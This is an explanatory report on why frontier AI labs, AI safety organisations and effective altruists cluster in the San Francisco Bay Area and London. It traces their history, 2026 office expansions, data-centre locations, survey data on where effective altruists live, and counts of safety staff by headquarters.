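# The concentration of frontier AI labs and effective altruism organisations in the US and UK, and its effects on talent and remote work

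## What are these organisations, and how did they come to share the same cities?

Most of the Western companies that build the most capable AI systems do so in the San Francisco Bay Area or London. Most of the organisations that work on the dangers of those systems are in or near the same two places, and so is much of effective altruism, the movement that supplied a good part of the field's early money and staff. This matters to anyone who wants to join from elsewhere, because employers in the field often want their staff nearby. This concentration took about twenty-five years to form, and a small number of people were responsible for much of it.

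### Labs, safety organisations and effective altruists

Frontier AI developers, or labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. AI safety organisations work mainly to reduce serious risks from advanced AI, through technical research, testing, policy work or training people. Effective altruism (EA) is more loosely defined. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, calls it "a research field and practical community" that looks for the best ways to do good and acts on them.

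Frontier AI labs and effective altruism (EA) organisations overlap, but less than outsiders tend to assume. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), an attempt to list everyone in the field by employer, includes OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind because they have their own safety teams, alongside charities, university groups and a British government institute. A commenter from one of the university groups objected that the list still misses many academics who do safety research without calling it that or joining an organisation that does, and the list's compiler agreed. Many safety researchers came to the subject through computer science or government and have no particular tie to EA.

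Many effective altruists have nothing to do with AI, and a person can spend a whole career in EA on malaria nets or the welfare of hens. Giving What We Can, the oldest of the Oxford EA groups, asks its members to give 10% of their income to effective charities. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Our history*, that group and its sister project 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, incubated The Life You Can Save and Animal Charity Evaluators in 2012.

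### Oxford

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) opened in 2005. It was based at Oxford University because its founder, the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, already worked there. He was a postdoctoral fellow when James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, gave the university more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Bostrom had met Martin some years earlier, and heard from another Oxford philosopher that Martin wanted to fund research on the future. A small part of the gift paid for a few people for three years. One of the first hires, Anders Sandberg, belonged to the same online community of transhumanists (people who want technology to improve human biology and lifespan) as Bostrom, and ended up lodging in the same house.

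FHI at first worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement. AI became a major focus only around 2010, when Bostrom was writing a book on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential) and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest.

Effective altruism grew up next door. Toby Ord, who became one of FHI's senior researchers, co-founded Giving What We Can in Oxford in 2009, and 80,000 Hours followed in 2011. By then the two groups wanted to employ people, so they needed a charity to sit above them both, and the charity needed a name. MacAskill (2014), in *The history of the term 'effective altruism'*, recounts the brainstorming, which produced such candidates as the Evidence-based Charity Association and the Big Visions Network. "Centre for Effective Altruism" won a vote on 5 December 2011. (MacAskill's later paper, *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, gives 3 December.)

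Seventeen people voted, and a dozen years later people from that email thread were still running much of the Oxford part of the movement. One voter, Niel Bowerman, was FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017 and has since become chief executive of 80,000 Hours. Another, Rob Gledhill, took over the umbrella charity in January 2024. William MacAskill and Nick Beckstead, who also voted, sat on its board until 2023.

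That umbrella charity, since renamed Effective Ventures, made new organisations easy to start by letting them use its legal status and sometimes its building. FHI moved into Trajan House in Oxford in 2021, and Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* for the year to June 2024 list the same building as the charity's registered office. The charity shared it with the university's Global Priorities Institute. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began in 2017 as an FHI programme and became the institute's largest team. It left the university in 2021 to get away from the philosophy faculty's rules, and then operated as an Effective Ventures project. FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, also helped to set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge in 2012 and became its first executive director.

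### The Bay Area

The Californian cluster is older. Its first organisation was the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. By MIRI's own account, the original goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, but it now argues that all such development should stop. The institute moved to the Bay Area in February 2005, according to the Alignment Forum's *The SF Bay Area*. In 2006, Yudkowsky, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel started an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, at Stanford University.

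The rationalists, a community interested in how to reason well and, in many cases, in AI risk, gathered around MIRI. This cluster and the one in Oxford were 5,000 miles apart, but their members read each other's work throughout. The rationalists' main forum, LessWrong, grew out of a group blog that FHI had started in Oxford in November 2006, and Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's conference on global catastrophic risk in 2008. Commenters on MacAskill's history found Yudkowsky using the phrase "effective altruist" in 2007, four years before the Oxford vote.

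A second organisation then moved west to be closer to a funder. GiveWell, which recommends charities based on evidence of their effects, had worked from the East Coast since it began. In 2011 it met Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who had just created a Bay Area foundation called Good Ventures. They planned to give away most of their wealth within their lifetimes (Karnofsky, 2012, *GiveWell and Good Ventures*). Tuna joined GiveWell's board. By February 2013 GiveWell had moved its whole staff, five full-time and one part-time, from New York to San Francisco, into an office it shared with Good Ventures.

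GiveWell's *Self-evaluation* from that month gives two reasons for the move. One was that GiveWell worked closely with Good Ventures. The other was that it hoped to find more receptive donors. Rich New Yorkers often sat on several charity boards and had already settled their priorities, whereas people in Silicon Valley might still be open to persuasion and might introduce their friends. GiveWell acknowledged that there were arguments on both sides. But its network in San Francisco was already about as strong as the one on the East Coast, and it thought the benefits of a good outcome would far outweigh the harm of a bad one. The move worked out rather well, and a side project called GiveWell Labs became Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a central funder of AI safety.

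Donors funded distant organisations as well as their neighbours. Open Philanthropy had given MIRI, across the bay in Berkeley, more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's page *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It also made two grants to FHI in Oxford, of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. People in the same small intellectual world already knew both recipients' work. The Oxford group had become known through a well-read blog and a few conferences. Living nearby is another way to become known, and may be the easiest for a newcomer with no publications.

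Effective altruism organisations from Oxford also set up in the Bay Area. 80,000 Hours moved there in 2016 and returned to the UK in 2019, and the Centre for Effective Altruism opened a Berkeley office in 2017. Individuals moved there too. In 2017 the Center for Applied Rationality, a Bay Area group that runs workshops on reasoning, surveyed its alumni. Among those it judged to have increased their expected impact, 29% said they had moved to the Bay Area because of the workshops, compared with 7% of the rest. This is decent evidence that the workshops brought people to the Bay Area, but weak evidence that moving makes people more useful, since the keenest alumni were presumably the most likely to move anyway.

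### DeepMind stays in London

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, which suggests that the labs did not all have to end up in California. The founders still needed American money. According to *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine feature on the company, Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to the Singularity Summit, where he gave a lecture as a pretext for a minute with Thiel, who became an early investor. A few months later, in January 2011, Hassabis presented at FHI's first conference on AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an occasional visitor to FHI, also invested. In a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he corrected the story that he was there from the start, explaining that his fund joined in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1%.

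DeepMind's founders travelled to raise money and then returned home. Google bought the company in 2014 for around £400 million and left it in London. Suleyman later argued that distance from "the sort of Valley way of doing things" had helped, and that the very best people will often work anywhere, as Business Insider's *DeepMind cofounder* reported. As a cofounder, he is not the best judge of why the company succeeded, but Hassabis evidently agrees with him about London. Ahmed (2026), in *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower*, described Hassabis in April 2026 as very happy to stay there.

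### From Google Brain to OpenAI to Anthropic

In San Francisco, new labs formed by splitting from existing ones. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and its admirers included Elon Musk, who soon gave money to FHI, and Sam Altman, who had just taken charge of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. Both helped found OpenAI in 2015. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) lists the other early backers as Thiel, the LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston of Y Combinator, and a few companies, with $1 billion promised between them. Most of the individuals listed were Silicon Valley investors who had known one another for years.

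The researchers also came from nearby. Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group, was based in Mountain View, about an hour's drive south of San Francisco. Ilya Sutskever left it to co-found OpenAI. Dario Amodei joined Google Brain in October 2015 and was at OpenAI by July 2016. Chris Olah, who studies what goes on inside neural networks, made the same move in 2018.

Between December 2020 and February 2021, a group of senior people left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. Fletcher and Khan name eight of them and say they left because they disagreed with OpenAI's approach to safety. They included Dario Amodei, who had been vice-president of research; his sister Daniela, vice-president of safety and policy; Tom Brown, lead author on the paper about GPT-3, OpenAI's best-known model at the time; and Olah. The founders lived around the Bay, as did most of the people they would want to hire, and they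 set up Anthropic in San Francisco, the same city as OpenAI. Their disagreement with OpenAI didn't require an office there, and many of the city's office workers were at home during the pandemic.

Safety organisations formed in the same way. Paul Christiano left OpenAI and started the Alignment Research Center in Berkeley in 2021, and its model-testing team became a separate organisation, METR, in 2023. Jan Leike spent a period at FHI and later led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). He left for Anthropic in May 2024, saying publicly that OpenAI's safety culture had fallen behind its products.

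Fletcher and Khan map about 60 named people across some 40 organisations, with OpenAI in the middle. The map is good evidence that a small group founded and refounded the leading labs. It is weaker evidence about geography, because it records employers rather than addresses and starts from companies that became famous. It would leave out someone who left Google Brain in 2016, went home to Toronto or Bangalore and started something that failed. The history therefore explains why the successful organisations cluster, but it doesn't establish whether clustering caused their success.

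### What has loosened

Oxford lost part of its hub when the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed on 16 April 2024. The philosophy faculty had barred it from raising money or hiring since 2020, and announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Sandberg blames suffocating bureaucracy, citing a small grant that took 308 emails to reach the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. Some people Ough spoke to thought FHI had brought some of this on itself by being so uncooperative. By the time it closed, much of the work on its old subjects had moved to labs, government agencies and charities.

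Effective Ventures is turning each of its projects into an independent organisation. It had taken money from the foundation attached to FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, and its trustees decided on the break-up a year after the collapse. Longview, which advises large donors, and BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses, left in February 2024. Giving What We Can left in August and GovAI in November.

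The labs have also moved away from EA, at least in public. Tasha McCauley, a trustee of Effective Ventures until March 2024, was on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman in November 2023. Altman returned within five days, and McCauley lost her seat. Anthropic's founders had more friends in the movement than most, but one of them, Daniela Amodei, told *Wired* in 2025 that she did not identify with the EA label.

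## Where do frontier AI developers work today, and what do they do in each place?

The companies that started in San Francisco and London now have offices on four continents. Most of the distant offices exist to sell products, help customers use them or deal with governments. The people who design and train the models still work mainly in the Bay Area and London, with growing numbers in New York, Seattle and a few other cities. The big leases of 2026 mostly add space in places where the companies already had offices.

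Comparing the labs' offices requires knowing what their job titles mean. The core of model research is pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, the model learns from a huge body of text and other data. Post-training turns the result into a usable assistant, partly by rewarding it for good answers. Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside a model, and safeguards staff look for customers who misuse it. Inference engineers keep finished models running, while "applied AI" staff help customers use them.

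### Anthropic

Anthropic's principal executive offices are in San Francisco, according to its *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public. The company had 85 employees at the start of 2023 and 300 by late that year, The Information reported at the time. By June 2026 it had roughly 5,000, according to Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026). Mentat is a news digest, so the figure is approximate. Google had about 32,000 employees when its revenue was similar.

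In July 2026 Anthropic said it would rent a 16-storey building at 330 Hudson Street in Manhattan and double its New York staff to 1,000 within the year, according to TMTPost's *消息称Anthropic扩张美国纽约办公室，员工规模将翻番至1000人*. New York was already the company's largest office outside San Francisco. The plan implies that about 500 people worked there in July, compared with a little over 200 in London in April. If the total of 5,000 is about right, New York had about 10% of the company's staff and London about 4%, and most of the rest probably worked in San Francisco.

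Job adverts are the best public guide to what each Anthropic office does, because the company lists a city for nearly every vacancy. The table below uses a November 2025 snapshot of Anthropic's vacancy page, *Join Our Team* (2025), and later snapshots from March and April 2026. It also uses four job boards that copy the company's adverts, Buildlist, Inference Jobs, refresh.cv and Zero G Talent.

| City | Examples of jobs Anthropic advertised there | Where listed |
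|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Pre-training, post-training, interpretability, safeguards, life-sciences research, public policy | Buildlist, Inference Jobs, refresh.cv, Anthropic |
| New York | Pre-training, post-training, product engineering, computing capacity | Buildlist, Anthropic, Anthropic |
| Seattle | Pre-training, post-training, product engineering, management of inference | Buildlist, Anthropic, Anthropic |
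| London | Pre-training, sales, help for public-sector customers, internal business software | Buildlist, refresh.cv, Anthropic |
| Dublin | Inference engineering, help for start-up customers, internal business software | Zero G Talent, refresh.cv, Anthropic |
| Washington, DC | Federal policy, government relations, federal sales | Anthropic, Inference Jobs |
| Tokyo | Sales through partner firms, revenue strategy | refresh.cv, Inference Jobs |
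| Sydney | Applied AI engineering | refresh.cv |

Job adverts make research look more spread out than it is. Anthropic advertised one pre-training job in San Francisco, Seattle or New York, but the person hired will work in only one of those cities. In another advert, the company said it preferred candidates from New York or the Bay Area because the team was already there. It also expected all staff to spend at least a quarter of their time in an office. The interpretability vacancy on Buildlist was only for San Francisco.

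Anthropic's London office does research as well as sales. One of the London vacancies was for "Pretraining Scaling", which is core model research. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in part of Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said around 60 of the 200-odd London staff are AI safety researchers, according to Mobile World Live's *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion* (2026). IT Channel Oxygen's *All aboard Claude* (2026) calls the 60 "AI researchers", which could include people who train models. Either way, researchers make up nearly a third of the office.

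Anthropic's other new offices in 2026 are smaller, or have at least been described in less detail. In Zurich it has rented 2,500 square metres, enough for about 150 people, according to FinanzNachrichten's *Presse: Anthropic mietet neue Büros* (2026), which cites the Swiss newspaper *Tages-Anzeiger*. In September it also announced an expansion in Cambridge, Massachusetts (Petersen, *Anthropic announces expansion in Cambridge*, 2026). Both cities are plausible places for research because many researchers and engineers already live there. Google has had engineers in Zurich for two decades and the city has a leading technical university, while Cambridge has Harvard and MIT.

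Anthropic's Singapore office, by contrast, may be mostly a sales office. It opened in October and is the company's fifth in the Asia-Pacific region, after Tokyo, Bengaluru, Seoul and Sydney, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic to set up fifth APAC office in Singapore* (2026). Anthropic gave no headcount. It signed an agreement with the government that provides for technical exchanges on testing models and responding to incidents, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*. But the figures it published were about customers, such as the 1,500 or more engineers at the government's technology agency who use its coding tool. Anthropic and the investment firm Hg also reportedly plan a consultancy for European companies, with hubs in London and Berlin, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European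 firms*. Those hubs would serve customers and would not need to train models.

### OpenAI

OpenAI is also headquartered in San Francisco. It had 770 employees in late 2023, up from 375 that February, and has grown a great deal since. It opened a London office in 2023 and announced in February 2026 that the city would become its largest research hub outside the US. It had 30 researchers there at the time and did not set a target number (Bowden, 2026, *OpenAI to Establish Its Largest International Research Hub in London*).

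Two months later OpenAI had about 200 people in London. Tech.eu's *OpenAI to move to first permanent London office* (2026) lists their work as research, engineering, customer support, enterprise, start-ups, policy, communications, marketing and sales. If the research team had not grown much since February, about one in seven of the London staff were researchers, half the proportion at Anthropic's London office. Even so, OpenAI's London teams contribute to the coding tool Codex and to future models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces first permanent London office in UK expansion push*.

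The new office, OpenAI's first permanent one in the UK, covers 88,500 square feet in King's Cross. RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027* reported that it has room for 544 people and that OpenAI expects to open it in 2027. The company has leased space for more than twice its current London staff, but it hasn't said how many of the new hires will be researchers.

OpenAI announced a laboratory in Singapore in May 2026, backed by S$300 million (about US$235 million) and with roughly 200 roles, as many people as its whole London office had a month earlier. Constantin describes it as OpenAI's first applied AI lab outside America. Applied work usually means fitting existing models to particular uses, so the name "lab" is weak evidence that anyone there trains frontier models.

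### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and newer companies

Google DeepMind, which has its head office in London, is the only leading Western lab based outside the US. It has been less centred on London since April 2023, when Google merged it with Google Brain in Mountain View. The lab now has researchers on both sides of the Atlantic working on safety and on Gemini, Google's main models.

Meta runs its AI work from Menlo Park, between San Francisco and Mountain View. It also has a London office in King's Cross and has had a research lab in Paris since 2015. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, built up its research staff in the Bay Area and put its largest computers in Memphis, Tennessee.

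Newer companies with frontier ambitions have also mostly started in the Bay Area. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which began with offices in Palo Alto and, unusually, Tel Aviv. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab in San Francisco. The founders already had colleagues in the Bay Area.

### London fills up

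*US AI giants are flocking to London* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI firms signed for 565,000 square feet of London offices in the first four months of 2026, compared with 211,000 in all of 2025 and 130,000 in 2024. By the end of April, they had another 288,000 square feet under offer.

Anthropic has leased 158,000 square feet at Regent's Place, near King's Cross, with space for about 800 people, roughly four times its London staff when it announced the move in April. If the 565,000 square feet includes both this lease and OpenAI's, the two companies account for about 44% of it. Two large deals in one spring are a poor basis for predicting the rest of the year. The other tenants are not all frontier developers. Firms adding staff or space include Cursor, which makes a coding tool, the software companies Databricks and Salesforce, and the video start-up Runway. Google is also moving teams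 into a new 11-storey building in King's Cross.

Mike Wiseman of the developer British Land gave the reason as "It's all about talent." He lets offices for a living, so he would say that, but the map supports him. Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all chosen to be within a short walk or bus ride of one another, and a researcher can change employer there without changing flat. (British start-ups now have to compete with them for the same people.)

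Politics may also have contributed to Anthropic's London expansion. Earlier in 2026 the Trump administration wanted Anthropic to remove restrictions on its models. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. City AM's *UK chief executives scramble as Anthropic expands London AI hub* reported that British officials tried to attract the company after the dispute. It's hard to know how much this mattered, since OpenAI had no such dispute and took its London lease a few days before Anthropic announced its own.

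### Does research leave the hubs?

Some research has moved out of the Bay Area. OpenAI and Anthropic are both recruiting people in London to work on the models themselves, and Anthropic advertises core training jobs in New York and Seattle. A strong engineer in any of those cities has a better chance of joining a frontier lab without moving than they would have had five years ago.

But by a rough count, OpenAI's and Anthropic's expansion outside San Francisco is mostly in London and New York. Their new London offices have room for about 940 more people than the two companies employed there in April, and Anthropic plans to add about 500 in New York. Anthropic's Zurich lease covers 150 people, some of whom may already work in the city, and OpenAI's Singapore lab has 200 roles. That makes around 1,800 extra places at most, with more than half in London and over a quarter in New York. The count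 mixes spare office space with planned hires, and it leaves out growth in San Francisco, which could easily be larger than all of these combined.

None of these plans shrinks a team in the Bay Area. The expansions have made London a larger hub (a city that people move to for this work) and may be turning New York into another. Zurich and Cambridge could follow on a smaller scale. Somebody moving from Lagos or Warsaw therefore has more cities to choose from.

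This outcome is unsurprising given American research on earlier technologies. Brookings' *New data shows that without intervention, generative AI jobs will continue to cluster* (2023) draws on work by the Stanford economist Nicholas Bloom and his team, who found that over two decades most disruptive technologies stayed highly concentrated in the places where they began. Middle-wage work spreads to new regions over time. A sales team in Tokyo and a training team in San Francisco fit that pattern fairly well, although sales jobs at Anthropic pay more than middle wages.

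Brookings counted job postings for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, across US metropolitan areas, though its figures are now dated. In the year to July 2023, ten areas had over 60% of the postings, and the Bay Area had nearly a quarter. An earlier count, covering 11 months, found nearly half in six coastal areas: San Francisco, San Jose, New York, Los Angeles, Boston and Seattle.

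Those numbers cover every employer that wanted generative AI skills, including ones that only used other companies' models. Jobs at frontier labs were probably more concentrated, since there were so few labs. Anthropic's adverts in 2026 are consistent with this, as the American cities where it offered core training jobs (San Francisco, New York and Seattle) were all among Brookings' six. If it does research in its Cambridge office, Boston will be a fourth. The adverts don't show whether the Bay Area's share of all AI postings has risen or fallen since 2023, because thousands of ordinary companies now hire for AI skills too.

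### Paris, Toronto and Hangzhou

All of this applies only to some Western developers. Mistral, the best-known European developer of large models, is in Paris. Cohere is in Toronto and had 275 employees in late 2023, when Anthropic had 300.

The bigger exception is China. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen family of models, both have their headquarters in Hangzhou. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through problems step by step. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) recounts DeepSeek's claim that R1 rivalled the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. DeepSeek developed the model under American restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China.

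These companies show that a team can build a very capable model outside San Francisco and London. They are much weaker evidence against clustering itself. DeepSeek and Alibaba are in the same city, and the three founders of Mistral, the leading French lab, came from the Paris offices of Meta and DeepMind. Perhaps the best reason to take the new offices in Zurich or Singapore seriously is that their staff may one day leave and start companies nearby, as people in San Francisco have done repeatedly.

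### The computers are somewhere else

Computing power is even more concentrated than staff, but in different places. The US had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in 2025, and China about 15%, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI that Gomes cites. (GPUs are the chips that do most AI training, and a cluster is many of them wired together.) All other countries combined, including Britain, had the remaining tenth or so.

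Gomes also reports a count of cloud regions, the groups of data centres from which companies rent computing power. Only 39 countries had any, and 30 had regions with GPUs. The US and China together had 49 such regions, and the rest of the world had 52. The count makes the distribution look more even because it gives a vast site in Virginia the same weight as a small one elsewhere.

Researchers can live far from the chips because only small files need to travel between them. A researcher sends the cluster code and instructions, and gets back charts, error messages and test scores. A delay of a tenth of a second between London and Tennessee makes no difference to a job that runs for weeks. Engineers pack the chips themselves close together because, during training, tens of thousands of them work on the same model and constantly exchange enormous volumes of partial results.

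Companies choose sites for data centres mainly by the supply of electricity and land, and by how quickly they can get permission to build. The Colossus 1 centre in Memphis has more than 220,000 GPUs and a capacity of 300 megawatts, about what 250,000 American homes use on average. Musk's company built it, but Anthropic now has exclusive use of it. The price is $1.25 billion a month, according to the investor newsletter Augment Pulse, which cites SpaceX's share prospectus. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected its payments to SpaceX to reach $3.1 billion a month by October and to total as much as $120.5 billion through 2029. Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, so a rival lab could be using those chips by the following spring without any researcher having to relocate.

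Under a second deal, agreed in August 2026, San Francisco-based Anthropic will pay the London firm Nscale $45 billion over six years for computing capacity in West Virginia (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*). Even some of the people who run the data centres work in the big cities. In March, Anthropic was advertising for a lead in data-centre facility operations in San Francisco or New York.

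Brookings argued in 2023 that the cost of computing and the need for rare skills tend to keep the training of large models in the established hubs. That is plausible if it means that only companies with rich investors can afford the chips, and that these companies are mostly in the Bay Area. It doesn't follow that staff have to be near the machines.

In April 2026, OpenAI paused Stargate UK, its flagship British data-centre project, because of high energy costs and regulatory hurdles, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI opens London office with room for over 500 employees*. But a few days later it announced the lease for its London office in King's Cross.

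## Where are the AI safety organisations, the effective altruists and their funders?

Effective altruists are spread much more widely than AI safety jobs and funding. In the latest survey of the movement, about one in eight respondents lived in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. By a rough count, two-thirds of technical AI safety staff work for organisations based in those two places. Funding is even more concentrated, with two funders in San Francisco accounting for about two-thirds of what the field's main funders planned to give in 2026.

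### Effective altruists

The best evidence on where effective altruists live is a survey of the community. It began in 2014, and the research organisation Rethink Priorities now runs it, according to the EA Forum's page *Effective Altruism Survey*. The newest results are from 2024, and Rethink Priorities' February 2026 digest, *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, still relies on them. People choose whether to take part, so the results over-represent those who are keen or whose local organiser repeatedly reminded them.

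In *EA Survey 2024*, Elsey and Moss found that 34.4% of respondents lived in the US and 13.5% in the UK, followed by Germany (7.0%) and the Netherlands (5.8%). Europe excluding the UK accounted for 32% in total. The other 20% lived elsewhere, mostly in rich countries such as Canada and Australia. The survey team commented that about 7% of the sample came from low- and middle-income countries, half of them from Brazil, India, China and the Philippines. More than four-fifths of the world's people live in low- and middle-income countries.

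London had the most respondents of any city (6.7%), followed by the Bay Area (5.7%), Washington (3.8%) and New York (3.3%). Together, the four had under a fifth of respondents, and most respondents lived outside the major hubs.

The share of survey respondents living in the US or UK fell from 55% in 2019, when Rethink Charity ran the survey, to 48% in 2024. The Bay Area's share fell from 9% to 5.7%, while London's hardly changed. Elsey and Moss warn against reading the city figures as growth or decline, because one energetic organiser can change a city's total. The drop across two countries is harder to explain by the work of individual organisers. Elsey and Moss think this drop may have levelled off since 2022.

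The 2024 survey was the first to cover where respondents came from. In the US, 12.4% came from another country, which is close to the share of all US residents born abroad, about one in seven. In the UK the figure was 34.1%. Switzerland had the highest, at 62%, with many of its effective altruists coming from Germany, while almost all respondents in Poland were Polish. Based on these shares and the number of respondents in each country, people who had moved to the UK were about 4.6% of all respondents, and people who had moved to the US about 4.3%. The UK has therefore taken in slightly more foreign effective altruists than the US, despite having well under half as many effective altruists overall. The survey didn't establish why they moved, and some will have come to study or for jobs unrelated to EA.

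British respondents were also the most involved. Elsey and Moss classed 41% of them as highly engaged, compared with 28% in the rest of Europe, 25% in the rest of the world and 24% in the US. In Oxford 72% put themselves in the top category, and in London and Washington about half did. UK respondents were still more engaged than US respondents when Elsey and Moss excluded Oxford.

The measure of engagement partly reflects who has a job at an EA organisation, so higher engagement among people who live near other effective altruists does not necessarily mean that living there made them more engaged. In 2019 the description of the top category gave working at an EA-aligned organisation as an example, and Rethink Charity pointed out that this would be harder for people outside the core areas. It also found that 24% of British respondents and 17% of Americans had worked for an EA organisation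 at some point, compared with 7% of respondents outside Europe and the US.

Only 21.9% of American and 25.8% of British respondents belonged to a local effective altruism group in 2024, compared with 40% to 80% in many other countries. This is probably partly because people in London or San Francisco can meet other effective altruists at work, while people in a city with only a handful rely on the local group to find them. The two EA Global conferences for 2026 listed in *Upcoming conferences* were in the Bay Area in February and London in May, while smaller events were in Bogotá, Istanbul, Singapore, India and the Philippines, among other places.

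### AI safety organisations

No one surveys AI safety staff in the same way, so the best starting point is Stephen McAleese's list of organisations, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. He estimated that the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff did technical safety work in 2025, and about 500 did non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. His figures for 2022 were 300 and 100.

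McAleese found organisations with Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, then used their websites to estimate how many people worked on safety. His estimates are useful but rough. The rows of his technical table add up to 629 FTEs, the figure in his text, but the total printed underneath is 645. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley commented that its true figure was nearer 18 than the 10 in the table. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge said its count was too high, because perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on relevant subjects.

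Safety staff at the labs are also hard to count. McAleese gives Anthropic 40 technical safety staff, fewer than the 60 or so safety researchers the company later reported in London alone, though a company may define "safety" more broadly than an outsider would. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, guessed that the people working on safety at the labs might fit on one transatlantic flight. A full flight would still carry more than the 90 or so people in McAleese's technical table.

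The critic from Berkeley, who also thought the list missed many academics, said that Chinese groups were notably absent from its technical half. The technical table has one, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with 10 FTEs. The non-technical table has four Chinese bodies with 35 FTEs in total, but 10 of those are counted for the China AI Safety and Development Association. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), by a contractor who mapped the field that spring, describes this association as a network with no staff of its own. McAleese's list is therefore a better guide to the Western field than to the field worldwide.

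The same notes show why a better list is hard to make. One funder held senior positions at four organisations, so a simple count would include him four times. The contractor wasn't on any organisation's list and would not have been counted. MATS, a Berkeley programme that trains safety researchers, paid for the mapping and planned to publish a formal report.

### Sorting the technical list by headquarters

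McAleese's tables don't include addresses, but most of the organisations have a well-known base. The table below excludes the three entries he marks as closed, leaving 604 FTEs. It counts each organisation's whole staff at its headquarters, university groups at their university, and Google DeepMind in London. A separate row covers the thirteen organisations that work mainly online, operate across several cities or have no clear base.

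| Headquarters | FTEs | Share | Largest entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bay Area | 283 | 47% | Anthropic (40), METR (31), Goodfire (29) |
| UK | 143 | 24% | AI Security Institute (50), Google DeepMind (30), Apollo Research (19) |
| Rest of the US | 66 | 11% | David Bau's group in Boston (12), groups at MIT and in Wisconsin (10 each) |
| Elsewhere | 36 | 6% | LawZero in Montreal and Yaodong Yang's group in Beijing (10 each) |
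| Remote or unclear | 76 | 13% | Apart Research (30), Timaeus (8) |

About 120 of the British FTEs are in London. Together with the Bay Area, that makes 403 out of 604, or two-thirds.

Google DeepMind is the hardest large employer to place because it has researchers in both London and California. Splitting its 30 FTEs evenly between them would raise the Bay Area's share to 49% and lower the UK's to 21%, without changing the two-thirds figure. How the remote organisations are counted matters more. Counting them all in the Bay Area would raise its share to 59%, and adding all of DeepMind's safety staff would raise it to 64%. If the remote organisations were all counted as "elsewhere", that row would triple to 19%, but the Bay Area would stay at 47%.

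Taking out the four labs in the table (Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta) doesn't change much either. The Bay Area would have 43% of the remaining 514 FTEs and the UK 22%, so safety research is concentrated in the Bay Area even outside the companies that build the models.

The British share is less stable. The AI Security Institute and DeepMind account for 80 of the 143 FTEs, so a single government decision could change the share a lot. McAleese also lists David Krueger's group of 15 under Cambridge, although Krueger has since moved to the University of Montreal. But adding the 60 safety researchers Anthropic reported in London would raise the UK share to 31%.

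The table places people at their organisation's headquarters, so a Berkeley charity with three researchers in Europe counts as entirely Californian. The true share of people living in the Bay Area is therefore probably a little lower than the table suggests. But these placements would have to be badly wrong for the true share in the field's two main hubs to be close to the 12.4% of effective altruists who live there. The two groups differ, since the survey of effective altruists includes students, donors and people who work on animal welfare.

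The Bay Area also led in an older count of vacancies. In March 2023 a forum user counted 112 AI safety and policy jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board. San Francisco had 61 (54%), London 16 (14%), and the other 35 were elsewhere or remote. The count covers one board on one day and is now dated, but it suggests that the Bay Area's lead does not result from how McAleese built his list.

LawZero is the most prominent exception. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in deep learning, founded it in Montreal, where he has taught for decades. Prague has two groups, GoodAI and one that studies how complex AI systems interact, each with five full-time-equivalent staff. In each case, as in Oxford in 2005, the founder was already in the city. These cases don't show that a less famous researcher could do the same in a city without a strong university or a patient funder.

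A leading lab nearby doesn't guarantee safety jobs. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* found that DeepSeek and xAI had essentially no safety teams.

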